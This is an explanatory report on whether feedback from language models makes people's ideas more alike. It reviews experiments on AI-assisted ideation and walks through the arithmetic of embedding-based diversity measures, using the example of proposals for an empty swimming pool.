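# Does AI feedback make people's ideas more alike? The evidence and how perceived diversity is measured

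## What AI feedback on ideas is, and what it means for ideas to be diverse

AI feedback on ideas is the response that a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, gives to an idea a person already has. It can be a score, a criticism, a question or a suggestion. Researchers in psychology, management and computer science study its effects on ideation, the stage of work in which people think up ideas, for example by brainstorming. One of their worries is that people who consult the same model may end up with similar ideas.

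Suppose a town can no longer afford to fill its outdoor swimming pool, and the council asks residents what to do with the empty basin. Four residents draft proposals for a skate park, a sunken garden, an open-air cinema and a fish farm. Each then asks the same chatbot what is wrong with the draft and revises it. If every reply brings up the cost of upkeep, all four might add a café to pay for it, which would make their proposals more alike. If the replies instead address the particulars of each draft, the garden might become a bog garden for plants that like standing water, and the cinema might use headphones to avoid disturbing the neighbours. The proposals would then differ more than they did before the feedback.

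Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, ran a similar study with 486 people in the UK. Participants had to find a new use for car features such as cameras, sensors or lights. In three of the five groups, people wrote down a first idea alone and then worked on it with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. One participant first suggested using car cameras for video calls. After a response from the model included the point that such cameras can work in low light and infrared, the idea became a way to detect threats and protect people.

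### Feedback, idea supply and polishing

A chatbot can do three different jobs for the resident with the skate park. If it replies that rain will collect in the basin and asks who would use the place besides skateboarders, that is AI feedback, and the resident still has to work out an answer. If it lists other uses for the pool, such as a roller disco or a climbing pit, that is idea supply, in which the AI gives a person ideas to use before or instead of their own. If it turns the words "skate park in the pool" into a well-written paragraph about a beginners' bowl that uses the existing slopes, that is polishing, in which the AI rewrites or explains an idea that the person supplied.

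The difference lies in where the content of the final idea comes from. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, tested supply and polishing separately. Their participants wrote metaphors for experiences such as a very boring class. Some first received five metaphors, with explanations, from a model. Others had to write their own metaphor before the model offered candidate explanations for it. The purest case of feedback is *Artificial intelligence enhances human creativity through real-time evaluative feedback* (de Chantal, Beaty and colleagues, 2025), which used AI to evaluate ideas instead of generating them. Its models responded in real time to people's solutions and sketches, including those of 36,198 participants at a year-long museum exhibit.

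Other researchers categorize uses of AI differently. *Large Language Model in Creative Work* reports an experiment in which experts and non-experts wrote advertisements, and compares using a model as a "ghostwriter" with using it as a "sounding board". Only the sounding board role is AI feedback. The ghostwriter role combines supplying content with polishing it, so if it has a harmful effect, the experiment cannot show which of the two caused it.

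In ordinary use, one person can ask a chatbot for feedback on ideas and for other kinds of help within ten minutes. The students in *Dataset of GenAI-Assisted Information Problem Solving in Education* (2026) asked for plain facts, the most effective approach to a problem, help with their writing, and feedback on their ideas ("Do you think my idea is good?").

Experiments also mix these roles, sometimes under labels that hide the mixing. Maier and colleagues classed both their "question mode" and their "suggestion mode" as led by the human, but according to the paper, the model opened each with three alternative ideas. Their results for "questions" are therefore results for questions combined with some supplied ideas. In the mode they classed as led by the model, the model took an idea of at most ten words and tried to make it more original and more useful, which goes well beyond editing the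 prose.

Suggestions are hard to classify even in principle. "Add floodlights, so people can skate after dark" is feedback because it responds to the resident's idea, but it also adds an idea from the model to the proposal. If forty residents get the same suggestion, many of the proposals the council receives will include floodlights.

*A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (Li, Padilla and colleagues, 2025) covers 61 studies, in which language models mostly generated and refined ideas. Far fewer studies used them to evaluate several ideas and select among them, so there is likely to be less evidence about AI as a judge of ideas than as a source of them.

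### Individual and collective diversity

Individual diversity is how much one person's ideas differ from one another, and collective diversity is how much ideas differ between people. One can increase while the other decreases.

Suppose three residents each write a list of three ideas for the council and show it to the chatbot before sending it. The chatbot tells each of them that the ideas on their list are all of one kind and suggests covering sport, growing things and entertainment. Each resident takes the advice and fills the gaps with the most obvious ideas.

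| Resident | List before feedback | List after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Skater | skate park, roller rink, climbing pit | skate park, vegetable beds, cinema |
| Gardener | vegetable beds, orchard, bog garden | vegetable beds, skate park, cinema |
| Film fan | cinema, puppet theatre, concert pit | cinema, skate park, vegetable beds |

We can roughly measure this by scoring a pair of ideas 0 if they are the same, 1 if they are different ideas of the same kind, and 2 if they are of different kinds. Within each list, the average pair scores 1 before the feedback and 2 afterwards, so each resident has some reason to feel more inventive. But pairs of ideas from two different residents all score 2 before the feedback. Afterwards, a third of those pairs are identical, and the average drops to about 1.3. The council receives only three of the nine different ideas it would have received without the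 feedback, each submitted three times.

Collective diversity is a property of the whole pool of ideas, so a resident who sees only their own idea can't judge it. They can form a view of that idea's quality, meaning roughly how original and useful it is. In many experiments, collective diversity is the only kind that can be measured. Maier and colleagues, for example, had each participant submit a single idea.

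Homogenization is a fall in collective diversity caused by a shared influence, which need not be AI. In *Cognitive fixation from Google searches hurts a team's ability to innovate*, Dolan (2025) reported on a psychology experiment in which Google helped individuals list more uses for everyday objects but hindered group creativity. According to *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025), language models increase the scale of homogenization because people everywhere increasingly rely on the same few models for many different tasks.

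### Why a varied pool is worth having

The council will build only one thing, so it should care far more about the best proposal than about the average one. If five proposals deserve marks of 2, 4, 5, 5 and 9 out of ten, their average is 5. If a chatbot instead leads everyone to the same sensible plan, worth 7, the average rises by two marks but the best mark falls from 9 to 7. Four of the five proposals also become useless to the council, because copies of a plan don't give it more to choose from. A research field choosing among hypotheses is in a similar position, although repetition has some value there because a second laboratory testing the same hypothesis may catch the first one's mistakes.

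Maier and colleagues found that a pool of ideas got better on average but narrower when the model rewrote people's ideas. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found the same for short stories whose writers could get ideas from a model. Dong and Yakura looked at which parts of the pool improved. Independent readers rated each metaphor for novelty and surprise on a scale of 0 to 100. Among native English speakers, having AI-supplied metaphors to draw on raised the weak end of the ratings by 7.5 points and the strong end by 4.5. Among non-native speakers, only about the weakest fifth gained measurably. Dong and Yakura conclude that supplied ideas improve the weak end of a pool but not the strong end. That fits the results for non-native speakers well, but it seems a little too strong for native speakers, whose strong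 end also improved.

Companies have the same interest as the council, but across more ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) explains that innovation managers typically try to assemble a portfolio of ideas instead of picking single winners. A portfolio of near-copies would not serve that purpose. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that separate sessions with a model tend to yield less varied ideas than separate people do, and warns that heavy reliance on such models could leave consumers with less to choose from.

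Concern about losing diversity assumes that some unusual ideas are good, since a pool of ideas can also be diverse because many of them are bad. When Dong and Yakura turned up the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, the only configuration that stood out for its diversity produced gibberish for about one word in seven. However, *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) found that, across three tasks, people working without AI produced valuable ideas in regions of meaning that AI rarely reached. If AI feedback steers people away from those regions, valuable ideas are lost, even if every proposal reads better.

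### Fixation

Part of the concern about shared influences rests on an older finding from the psychology of creativity, that people tend to stay close to an example or first idea they have seen. This tendency is called fixation. In 1991 Jansson and Smith had student designers work on problems such as a car-mounted bicycle rack and a spill-proof coffee cup, and showed some of them pictures of existing solutions. According to *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?* (Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso, 2017), the students who saw the pictures tended to repeat key features of them, even when those features contradicted the brief and the students had been instructed to avoid them.

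Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, measured the effect by having 94 college students invent toys and imaginary creatures. About half of the students first looked at three examples for 90 seconds. Every example creature had four legs, antennae and a tail. Students who had seen them gave tails to 37% of their own creatures and antennae to 17%, compared with 15% and 5% for the other students. In a later experiment in the same series, asking people to make their creations very different from the examples did not reduce the copying. Smith, in *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas*, attributes this to memory. Each time an idea comes to mind, it becomes easier to recall again and makes it harder to think of other ideas the person knows.

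Seeing an example does not always cause fixation. *Fixation Effects* (1993) reported that attempts to repeat the design result had been largely unsuccessful, and that apparent fixation depended a good deal on how familiar people already were with the kind of example they saw. There is also evidence that AI output can cause fixation. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), designers sketched avatars for a chatbot, and those who saw AI-generated images fixated more than those who used ordinary sources of inspiration or none. Some shifted from fixating on the example they had been given to fixating on the AI's images. But a critical question about one's own draft gives a person much less to copy than an image does, and may even make them less attached to their first idea.

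### What would count as an answer

People who use chatbots may differ in other ways from people who do not, so comparing the two groups would reveal little about the effect of feedback. In a randomized experiment, researchers assign people by chance to get feedback or not, so a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the feedback. Researchers preregister a study by recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data, which lets readers tell predictions from patterns noticed afterwards. Dong and Yakura preregistered their comparison of the writing conditions, and say that their later attempt to simulate the writers with AI was not part of that plan.

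Preregistration is especially useful here because there are many reasonable ways to measure how alike ideas are, and the choice can change the result. Dong and Yakura found that AI-polished metaphors were about as diverse as those written without AI when they compared the metaphors alone, but clearly more alike when they included the explanations.

This report therefore asks two questions. The first is whether people who get feedback from the same model end up with more similar ideas than they would have had without it. The second is whether people reading a pool of ideas would notice any difference when a computed measure shows that the pool has become less diverse. Such measures usually turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate the cosine similarity between embeddings.

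## Why shared feedback could pull ideas together or push them apart

Feedback can make people's ideas more alike only if they revise them in response to it, and in a similar direction. If forty residents ignore the chatbot's comments, or each revise in a different direction, the council's pool of ideas stays as varied as it was.

### A pull toward one point

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers come from no experiment. Treat each idea as a point, so that similar ideas lie close together, and suppose that feedback moves every idea a fraction *a* of the way toward a target *m*:

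new idea = (1 − *a*) × old idea + *a* × *m*

If feedback moves every idea a fraction *a* of the way toward the same target, the difference between any two ideas shrinks to (1 − *a*) of its old value, because the target cancels out. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it shrinks to (1 − *a*)². With *a* = 0.3, distances fall to 70% and variance to 49%.

We can place the four swimming-pool proposals on a scale from 0 (silent) to 100 (deafening). One hypothetical chatbot steers everybody toward 50, a moderately lively spot. The last column shows a chatbot that steers people away from 50.

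| Proposal | Draft | After a pull of 0.3 | After a push of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish farm | 20 | 29 | 11 |
| Sunken garden | 30 | 36 | 24 |
| Open-air cinema | 60 | 57 | 63 |
| Skate park | 80 | 71 | 89 |

The gap between the fish farm and the skate park starts at 60. The pull cuts it to 42, and the push widens it to 78. The target cancels out of the gap, so its quality makes no difference to the result. A chatbot that pulls everyone toward a brilliant idea makes their ideas just as alike as one that pulls equally hard toward a dull idea.

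A pull of 0.3 is plausible for advice in general. Psychologists calculate the "weight of advice" by dividing the distance a person moves by the distance to the advice, and *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* gives 0.3 as the typical mean. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved their estimates 32% of the way to the advice when the description of the adviser implied low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it implied high quality. Those experiments dealt with estimates, though, and it is unknown whether people treat advice about a sunken garden the same way.

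The average weight of advice can also be the same when some people adopt the advice completely and others ignore it. Suppose three residents in ten replace their proposal with the target and seven keep their drafts. The average weight of advice is still 0.3, but if the target sits in the middle of the pool, variance falls only to 70% of its original level, compared with 49% when everyone moves 30% of the way to the target. If the target is more than about 1.2 standard deviations from the middle, variance rises, because the pool now has a distant clump of identical proposals. A council might reasonably doubt that this counts as more diversity.

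Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, derive a pull of this kind from a theoretical model. The AI estimates what each user wants by taking a weighted average of what people in general want and what the user tells it. The vaguer the user's message, the more weight the typical preference gets. Since explaining oneself takes effort, people with ordinary tastes accept the default. People with less ordinary tastes explain themselves, but on average still end up closer to the middle than they would like. People with the most unusual tastes work without the AI.

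Castro and his co-authors prove that when everyone uses the AI, the results vary less than people's preferences do, even though every user behaves rationally and the AI makes no mistakes. Their theory concerns AI that produces the finished work. Someone who asks for feedback has already written a draft, from which the AI can infer a good deal about what they want. By the same reasoning, feedback should narrow the range of ideas less than having the AI supply them.

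### Pushing people away, or in their own directions

If feedback moves every idea 30% farther from the common answer, the distances between ideas grow to 130% of their original size and the variance to 169%. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) proposes a tool based on roughly this principle, which shows users the AI's consensus so that they can avoid it. But advice to avoid the obvious may lead everyone to the second most obvious idea.

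Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tried something similar on 15 language models, with no people involved. They asked for metaphors on twelve topics, and one version of the prompt told the model to consider what most language models would produce and then choose a different approach. The effective number of ideas (how many equally common ideas would give the same spread) rose only from 3.34 to 3.97, which could easily be chance. But under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% of classifiable responses to about 35%.

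Feedback might also move each person toward a different target, and the effect then depends heavily on where the targets come from. Suppose the chatbot gives each resident a different improvement unrelated to their draft. With *a* = 0.3, the new variance is 49% of the drafts' variance plus 9% of the targets' variance. If the targets are as spread out as the drafts were, the total is 58% of the drafts' variance, only slightly more than the 49% left by a single shared target. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) raises the possibility that several assistants, or assistants with specialized roles, would expose writers to a wider range of ideas than one generalist. By this arithmetic, the gain would be small unless the assistants' suggestions differed wildly.

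The result changes if the chatbot starts from the draft. If each idea moves in a direction unrelated to its starting point and to the other ideas' movements, the original differences remain and the movements add more variance. The bog garden and the cinema with headphones are examples.

There is evidence that AI comments are specific to the work they address. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) compared a language model's comments on scientific papers with those of human reviewers. For papers from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the overlap was 39.23%. It dropped to 3.91% when the researchers shuffled the model's comments between papers, so the comments were not generic.

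*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) found that comments on student essays from six language models were 27–50% more alike than human comments, as measured by embeddings. Requests to elaborate or simply write more appeared in 28% of the models' comments and 18% of the human ones, and the models' comments contained fewer questions. A comment can fit an essay and still be a common type of comment. A comment like "Say more about this" doesn't specify what to add, so similar comments need not lead to similar revisions.

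### What would make the target shared

The simplest reason AI feedback might steer people toward the same target is that they give similar prompts to the same language model. Residents answering the council's brief would all paste in the same brief, and only their drafts would differ. Different models can also give very similar answers to the same prompt. When Schaeffer's team asked different models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 responses compared it to a river.

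*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) had already argued that language models resemble one another. The study collected 50 answers to each prompt from each of 25 models, and the 50 most similar answers came from about eight different models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this number would be 1 if the models were distinct and about 22 if they were interchangeable, so eight is hard to interpret. The study also had no human answers for comparison, and people reuse ideas too, such as comparing time to a river, which dates back to Heraclitus. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

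Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three creativity tests to 22 language models and 102 people in *We're Different, We're the Same*. One test asked for creative uses of objects such as a fork or a hammer, another for a chain of words in which each word follows from the last, and the third for ten words as unrelated as possible. For the main comparison, they used only seven of the models, each from a different company. They turned each set of answers into an embedding and measured the cosine distance between embeddings (1 minus cosine similarity), so a higher distance means more different answers.

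| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for objects | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Word chain | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models were about as original as the people, scoring slightly higher on two tests and slightly lower on the word chain. Their similarity appears only when they are compared with each other.

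Wenger and Kenett checked several other explanations. The format of the answers accounts for part of the gap in the object test, but the models were still closer together than people when only one-word answers were kept (0.708 against 0.850). A prompt that demanded bold answers and promised $200 for the best score raised the models' distance from 0.459 to 0.576, still well short of the human figure. Switching to another company's model would not help much either, since in a ten-object version of the test, five models from Meta's Llama family were about as far apart (0.441) as models from rival companies (0.445). In Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*, Wenger attributes the similarity to companies training their models on the same data, "the entirety of the internet", with the same goal.

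*Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (Azad and Baten, 2026) makes a similar comparison with newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on stories, slogans and uses for objects. It divides the diversity of each model's answers by the diversity of people's answers, so a ratio of 1 means the two are equally diverse. All nine combinations of model and task fell below 1, and GPT-5.4's smartphone slogans had a ratio of only 0.179. The gap for object uses was much smaller, with ratios from 0.715 to 0.938, when Azad and Baten counted repeated uses instead of comparing embeddings.

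Developers can apparently reduce this problem. When Azad and Baten prompted the models with a range of personalities, eight of the nine ratios improved, and the ratio for Claude's slogans rose from 0.673 to 0.960.

All of this evidence concerns language models that produce ideas. A model that always produces river metaphors might still comment quite differently on two people's metaphors. A tendency to give the same answer matters for feedback only if it also affects the comments.

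### When only some people use AI

In the cases so far, everyone uses the chatbot. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens when only a share *x* of the population, called the adoption rate, uses it. The paper defines collective diversity as the average dissimilarity between two ideas drawn at random from the pool.

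Both ideas come from people working without AI with probability (1 − *x*)², and both come from AI users with probability *x*². The remaining pairs, with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*), contain one of each. Weighting the average dissimilarity of each kind of pair by its probability gives

D(*x*) = (1 − *x*)² N + *x*² W + 2*x*(1 − *x*) B

Here N is the diversity of ideas produced without AI, W is the diversity of ideas produced with AI, and B is the average dissimilarity between an idea from one pool and an idea from the other. Multiplying out the brackets shows that diversity is quadratic in the adoption rate:

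D(*x*) = N + 2(B − N)*x* + (N + W − 2B)*x*²

Suppose N = 0.60, W = 0.50 and B = 0.60. The middle term vanishes and D(*x*) = 0.60 − 0.10*x*². Diversity is 0.575 when half the population uses AI and 0.50 when everyone does. Only a quarter of the eventual loss has happened at half adoption, and only a hundredth at 10% adoption. A study done shortly after a tool's launch could therefore find almost no homogenization, even if the tool would cause a lot of it later.

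Diversity can also rise before it falls. If B is 0.70 instead, because AI leads people to ideas that others rarely have, diversity rises to about 0.63 when a third of people use AI, returns to 0.60 at two thirds, and falls to 0.50 when everyone uses it, as before. Some of the curves Nguyen and colleagues measured peak at partial adoption.

The equation follows from arithmetic and is exact as long as N, W and B stay constant as adoption grows. They may change, because people who don't use chatbots still read the work of people who do. People who choose AI may also differ from those who decline it. To test the second possibility, Nguyen and colleagues let some participants choose whether to use AI. Diversity was within 0.03 of the value the equation gives, on a scale where 1 is the level without AI.

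People might also stop using AI once too many others do. In a game Azad and Baten set out, a person who uses the same model as ten others loses 73–96% of the value they place on being distinctive. A rational person would then use the AI only if it offered a large benefit. But a resident who sees only their own proposal can't weigh that loss.

### What to expect from scores, questions and suggestions

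The two accounts, a pull toward a shared target and movement from each person's own draft, predict different things for different kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | Pull toward a shared target | Movement from each person's own draft |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Little change after one score, more convergence over many rounds | Little change, or some scatter as people abandon low-scoring ideas |
| Question | Convergence only where the question has an obvious answer | Ideas stay as varied or move apart |
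| Concrete suggestion | The most convergence, especially among similar drafts | Ideas move apart if the suggestions differ from draft to draft |

A score gives people no idea to copy, but it can still make their ideas more alike if they keep revising until it goes up. This is because an AI judge with consistent preferences will reward the same features in everyone's work (the experiments on scoring show which ones). The number of attempts should therefore matter more for scores than for other feedback.

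A question leaves the person to supply the content. Forty residents asked who besides skateboarders would use the place can give forty different answers, but if they are asked "How will you pay for the upkeep?", they may all suggest a café.

Fixation implies the same ranking as the shared pull, with suggestions the riskiest because they are the easiest to copy. However, Maier and colleagues predicted before their experiment that pools would be more diverse when the language model asked questions or made suggestions than when it took the lead or acted as an ordinary chatbot. They reasoned that the person would still do the main creative work in the first two cases. On that view, who does the work matters more than whether the feedback contains something to copy.

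We can't work out from theory alone how strong the pull is for real ideas, whether people blend advice into their drafts or replace their drafts with it, or what they would have done without it. Suppose residents who revise without help also drift toward the obvious improvement, enough to shrink the distances between their ideas to 80% of what they were. If feedback shrinks them to 70%, it accounts for only 10 of the 30 points, but comparing only drafts with revisions would attribute all 30 to the chatbot. An experiment that keeps everyone's first drafts and has a control group revise alone can separately measure how far people move and whether they move the same way.

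## How software measures the diversity of ideas

Most researchers use software to measure how alike a set of proposals is, because comparing them by hand would take too long. Two hundred proposals, for example, make 19,900 pairs. The software turns each proposal into an embedding, then summarizes the distances between the embeddings as a single number. Researchers' choices at both steps can change the result.

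### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding model is a neural network trained to give similar lists of numbers to texts with related meanings. Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, common in research on ideas, turns a text of any length into 512 numbers, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536. People can't interpret the individual numbers, but software can compare two lists to estimate how similar the texts are in meaning.

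An invented embedding with only five numbers makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose the numbers record whether a proposal for the empty swimming pool involves skating, plants, films, fish or a café. A skate park is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and a skate park with a café is (1, 0, 0, 0, 1). For two lists *u* and *v*,

cosine similarity = (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + …) / (length of *u* × length of *v*)

where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A skate park with a café and a garden with a café have one feature in common, so the top of the fraction is 1. Each list has length √2, so the bottom is 2 and the similarity is 0.5. Without the cafés it would be 0, and two identical proposals score 1. The cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) is therefore 0.5 with the cafés and 1 without them.

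### Four proposals, five measures

Suppose the council receives four proposals from the east of the town and four from the west. Two of the eastern proposals are for identical skate parks, and the other two are for identical gardens. The western proposals are for a skate park, a garden, a cinema and a fish farm, each with a café. Which set is more diverse?

The most common measure is the mean pairwise distance, the average distance over all pairs of ideas. With *n* ideas,

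mean pairwise distance = sum of the distances between all pairs / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

The east has two pairs of copies at distance 0 and four pairs at distance 1, so it scores 4/6, or 0.67. All six western pairs are 0.5 apart, so the west scores 0.50. The east gets the higher diversity score, although it offers the council only two different plans.

Doshi and Hauser used the distance to the centroid for their short stories. A centroid is the average of a group of embeddings, and each idea's score is its distance from the centroid of all the other ideas:

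centroid distance = average of (1 − similarity between an idea and the centroid of the others)

For an eastern skate park, the other eastern proposals are one skate park and two gardens, so their centroid is (1/3, 2/3, 0, 0, 0) and the skate park's distance from it is 0.55. The distance for a western proposal is 0.39, so the east scores higher again.

A minimum spanning tree gives the opposite result. Imagine tying the ideas together with as little string as possible, so that you can get from any idea to any other along the string. That takes *n* − 1 pieces, and the measure is their average length:

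tree distance = total length of string / (*n* − 1)

Identical ideas take no string to connect, so connecting the east's skate parks to its gardens takes only one piece of length 1, and the east scores 0.33. Connecting the west's ideas takes three pieces of length 0.5, and the west scores 0.50.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted a measure from ecology, where researchers convert a population of common and rare species into an equivalent number of equally common ones. The calculation starts with a table of the similarities between all *n* ideas, divided by *n*. Its eigenvalues, written λ, add up to 1 and describe how the ideas are spread over independent directions of meaning. Then

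Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The score is 1 if all the ideas are identical and *n* if they have nothing in common. The east has two eigenvalues of 0.5 and two of 0, which gives a score of exactly 2. The west has one of 0.625 and three of 0.125, which gives 2.93. The west's four plans count as about three because they all include a café.

Finally, we can sort the proposals into categories and count the categories. By main use, the east has two and the west has four.

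| Measure (higher means more diverse) | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Centroid distance | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Tree distance | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Vendi score | 2.00 | 2.93 |
| Number of main uses | 2 | 4 |

The results differ because "diverse" has several meanings. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes variety (how many kinds there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread over them) and disparity (how different the kinds are). The west has more variety but less disparity than the east.

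Su and colleagues tested 21 measures on collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, increasing variety, balance or disparity one at a time and checking whether the scores rose too. Mean pairwise distance did well on simulated data, but on real sentences its correlation with the correct order fell by about half, and they advise against using it. Graph entropy, which summarizes a network built from the sentences' embeddings, did best on the real sentences, with an average correlation of 0.88. The Vendi score reached 0.77. The benchmark didn't include sets of a few dozen paragraph-long proposals, so these results may not carry over to them.

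Measures also give conflicting results on real ideas. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues had GPT-4 invent products for college students, once with examples of good ideas in the prompt and once without. The examples made the products slightly less diverse by mean pairwise distance (0.572 with examples, 0.586 without) but slightly more diverse by centroid distance (0.361 with, 0.350 without). But in every comparison with human ideas, in their own data and in three earlier studies, the AI ideas were less diverse on all three of the researchers' measures (pairwise, centroid and tree).

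The size of the gap still depended heavily on the measure. One of the earlier studies compared 774 uses for objects from Dutch students with 781 from GPT-3. The mean pairwise distance was only 2% lower for GPT-3, but the tree distance was 38% lower. GPT-3's ideas were spread almost as widely as the students' but had much closer neighbours, similar to the eastern proposals.

The Vendi score is easier to interpret than an average distance. According to *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025), a set with a score of *v* is as diverse as *v* completely dissimilar samples. If a large set is divided equally among unrelated kinds of idea, going from ten kinds to twenty raises the average distance only from about 0.90 to about 0.95, but it doubles the Vendi score from 10 to 20.

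The score depends on how it is calculated, so it isn't a literal count of different designs. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) found that 73 websites built with AI had a score of 12.0 (95% confidence interval 9.1 to 15.0), using a version of the measure that gives more weight to common designs. Comparing only the top part of each page raised the score to as much as 16.3, and sorting the sites into types gave 6 or 8 effective designs, depending on the formula.

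### When differences in wording look like differences in meaning

In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia object that embeddings respond to wording as well as meaning. They had asked people and language models for fitness product ideas. One person suggested eating more fruit and vegetables every day, and another suggested eating plenty of fruit every day, with examples such as apples and cherries. The two ideas are nearly the same, but their cosine similarity was only 0.37. Two AI ideas, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, scored 0.71, largely because both had sensors, tracking and a companion app. If this happens often, embeddings make human ideas look too diverse and AI ideas too alike.

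The fruit ideas differ mainly in their phrasing, while the kettlebell and the jump rope do share features. Whether 0.71 is too high for that pair depends on how much those features matter. Someone who already owns three fitness apps might find the two products quite similar.

Length can have the same effect as the companion app. In the invented embedding, two western proposals have a similarity of 0.5 because they share one feature and each has one of its own. If every proposal also gained a car park and toilets, the similarity would rise to 0.75, but the council would still be choosing between a skate park, a garden, a cinema and a fish farm. A chatbot that tells everyone to add practical details could therefore raise measured similarity without changing anyone's main idea.

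### Coding ideas into categories

Deng and colleagues replaced embeddings with 28 categories in three groups, and gave every idea one category from each group.

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Industry context (9) | strength, cardio, mobility, balance, body composition, recovery, mental wellbeing, general wellness, none |
| Psychological need (9) | progress, motivation, personalization, convenience, fun, belonging, self-expression, novelty, none |
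| Product form (10) | wearable, app, smart equipment, traditional equipment, immersive technology, clothing and accessories, consumables, furniture, coaching or subscription, outdoor installation |

Claude, Anthropic's model, drafted the categories from the ideas. The researchers then merged categories that overlapped, split some that combined two things, and added new ones for common ideas that didn't fit anywhere. GPT-4o did the final sorting, and an idea could fall into more than one category. For example, a portable dumbbell set for use on holiday counts as strength, convenience and traditional equipment.

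They then calculated three scores: the number of categories that appear in a set, the number of different three-part combinations (at most 9 × 9 × 10 = 810), and the average number of groups, from 0 to 3, in which two ideas differ. For example, a set might contain a coaching subscription that helps runners track their progress and a smart weight that does the same for lifters. This set covers five categories and two combinations, and its two ideas differ in two of the three groups.

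The study compared 99 people with 99 separate GPT-4o sessions, each producing ten ideas. The people's ideas covered all 28 categories and 208 combinations, while GPT-4o's covered 23 categories and 89 combinations. Two newer models covered even fewer combinations, 68 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. So human ideas were still more diverse on a measure that ignored wording.

The size of the gap differed between measures. To compare measures with different units, the researchers repeatedly drew groups of ten people and groups of ten AI sessions, then divided the gap between people and GPT-4o by how much the scores varied from group to group. This ratio was 16.4 for centroid distance and between 5.0 and 6.8 for the category scores, but only 4.6 for another embedding measure. That measure links any two ideas with a similarity above 0.80, treats each linked cluster as one concept, and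 reports the percentage of unique concepts.

Deng and colleagues say in the body of the paper that embedding measures tend to exaggerate the gap. Their appendix supports this for centroid distance but not for unique concepts, and they conclude there that the comparison doesn't establish a single true gap. The 16.4 is also large partly because it was calculated by dividing by the variation between groups of GPT-4o sessions, which was very small for centroid distance.

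Categories have weaknesses too. When Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated the sorting, it agreed with GPT-4o on 77% of the labels, and least often on psychological needs. Sorting by category also misses differences that the categories' designers didn't think of. An app that turns a hike into a treasure hunt and one that turns it into a ghost story might both be labelled cardio, fun and app, and so count as the same idea. Each new topic also needs its own list of categories, because a list made for fitness products wouldn't work for swimming pools.

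### Rewriting every idea in the same style

Terwiesch and colleagues still used embeddings but tried to remove the differences in style. They had 200 product ideas from students and 200 from GPT-4, half of which GPT-4 produced with examples in the prompt. The students used rhetorical questions, exclamations and personal remarks, while GPT-4 wrote in uniform third-person prose. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rewrite all 400 ideas as plain product listings. Claude had to keep all the content, add nothing, and stay within five words of the original length.

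| Gap in average cosine similarity between GPT-4's ideas and students' ideas | Before rewriting | After rewriting | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without examples | 0.193 | 0.154 | 80% |
| GPT-4 with examples | 0.207 | 0.186 | 90% |

Adjusting for word count as well reduced the gaps only slightly more, to 0.149 and 0.177. Style and length therefore explain at most about a quarter of the gaps in this study.

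This addresses the fruit example well. If human ideas had looked diverse only because people phrase things differently, most of the gap should have disappeared once all the ideas were in the same style. The rewriting doesn't address the kettlebell example, because Claude had to keep all the content, so stock features such as sensors and a companion app would remain and still make different products look alike. Coding by category handles that problem better, because the kettlebell and the jump rope would probably be coded under different industry contexts.

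The remaining 80% to 90% is only a rough estimate of the difference in content. It may be too high if some of the students' style survived, or too low if Claude removed some of what was unusual in their ideas. The check also covers only one embedding model, one measure and one kind of product, so wording could matter more with others.

The same check would be useful in experiments on feedback, where people write both the drafts and the revisions but may pick up phrases from the chatbot. Rewriting both versions with the same prompt would show how much of any increase in similarity comes from those phrases. The check would be even more useful where the AI writes part of the text, as in the experiments on polishing.

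### The embedding model and the comparison pool

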